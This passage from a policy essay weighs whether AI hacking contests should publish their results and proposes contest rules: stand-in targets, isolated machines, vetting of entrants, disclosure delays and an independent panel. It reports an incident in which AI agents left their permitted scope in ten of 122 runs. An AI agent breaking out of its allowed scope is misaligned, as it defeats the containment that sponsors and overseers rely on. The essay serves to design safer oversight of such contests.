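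Lawmakers need public evidence too. After the public final in 2016, a Senate committee urged the Pentagon to explore automated tools for finding flaws. A classified contest would have reached far fewer members of Congress and none of their constituents, and people asked to support an expensive or intrusive law will reasonably want to see why it is needed. Cary showed how closely China followed DARPA's contest, but he still recommended that the United States hold more public contests with larger prizes.

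Publication also exposes mistakes. Outsiders found that part of an early gain in hacking scores came from faulty test programs, and that DARPA's count of real flaws included some that maintainers did not regard as security problems. Fewer people can catch such errors in a secret contest. Secrecy also gives more people the power to suppress embarrassing results. An AI company might want to hide a high danger score, or an agency that it had paid for a dangerous method.

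These arguments are strong, and for software they seem decisive on the first two levels in the table. Sponsors should routinely publish that a capability exists, the scores, and the effort behind each score, such as the token budget and the number of attempts. None of the arguments requires publishing a working attack. Defenders can prepare for an attack without a copy of it, and the software's maker, the only party that needs a copy, can receive it privately.

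Publicity is harder to justify in biology because defenders cannot respond quickly. DNA suppliers and health agencies can still do more if they know a model has improved. A sponsor could brief them first and give the public a general statement that doesn't name the step the model made easier.

### Rules for a contest

A sponsor has to make most of the safety decisions before anyone enters, because the choice of targets limits what can leak. The simplest protection is to use stand-in targets, like the programs invented for the 2016 contest. If the contest needs real software, the sponsor should have a contact at every targeted project before it starts, so that someone reads the reports.

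Entries should run on the sponsor's machines, with no internet access except to the approved AI models. In the British incident of July 2026, agents left the permitted scope in ten of 122 runs. At that rate, a contest with 5,000 runs would produce about 400 breaches. Most contests would have better controls and a lower rate, but few in-house teams run so many agents at once for strangers. Isolation makes the results somewhat less realistic, and a sponsor should say so when it publishes them.

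Vetting should depend on what entrants receive. Anyone can attack a protected model that is already on sale. A model without safeguards should go only to people whose identity and record the sponsor has checked, partly because of Rethink Priorities' worry that a careless bounty hunter might try a method on real people. The Tianfu Cup suggests also asking every entrant whether an employer or a government can demand a copy of what they find. An honest answer may rule out some talented people, but the sponsor may still want them for contests on stand-in targets, where they would learn nothing they could use to harm anyone.

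Delaying publication works only while nobody else finds the same method. If other groups find it at random, after *m* months on average, the chance that it is still undiscovered after *t* months is e^(−*t*/*m*). After a six-month delay, that chance is about 78% if the average is two years, but only about 14% if the average is three months, in which case attackers probably have the method before the delay ends. A delay should therefore be just long enough for makers to repair the flaw and users to install the repair. Google's Project Zero gives makers 90 days, which is a sensible default for software. A method of getting weapons advice from a model should never be released automatically, because there is no date by which everyone will be safe from it.

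The sponsor should also name the body that makes these decisions in the contest's published rules. Every obvious candidate has a conflict of interest. The company that owns the model has sales to protect, the contestants want publicity, and an intelligence agency may prefer to keep an attack for its own use. The United States already has a procedure for that last conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh whether to tell a maker about a flaw or keep it secret. Sending a contest's findings through that process would give foreign companies, and many American ones, reason to suspect that the contest was a way to collect attacks for government use, like the Tianfu Cup. It would be safer for the sponsor to promise in advance to report every flaw in real software to its maker.

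For everything else, a small panel could decide. It would include network defenders, a specialist in the danger under study and at least one person from outside the sponsoring agency. Because American prize law protects entrants' intellectual property, entrants would have to agree when they sign up to let the panel control publication. The sponsor could hold back part of the prize until the publication delay ends, to discourage entrants from publishing early. The panel should have a fixed deadline, perhaps 30 days after the contest. If it misses the deadline, the sponsor would publish the scores and a general warning but keep the harness and the attacks unpublished until the panel rules on them.
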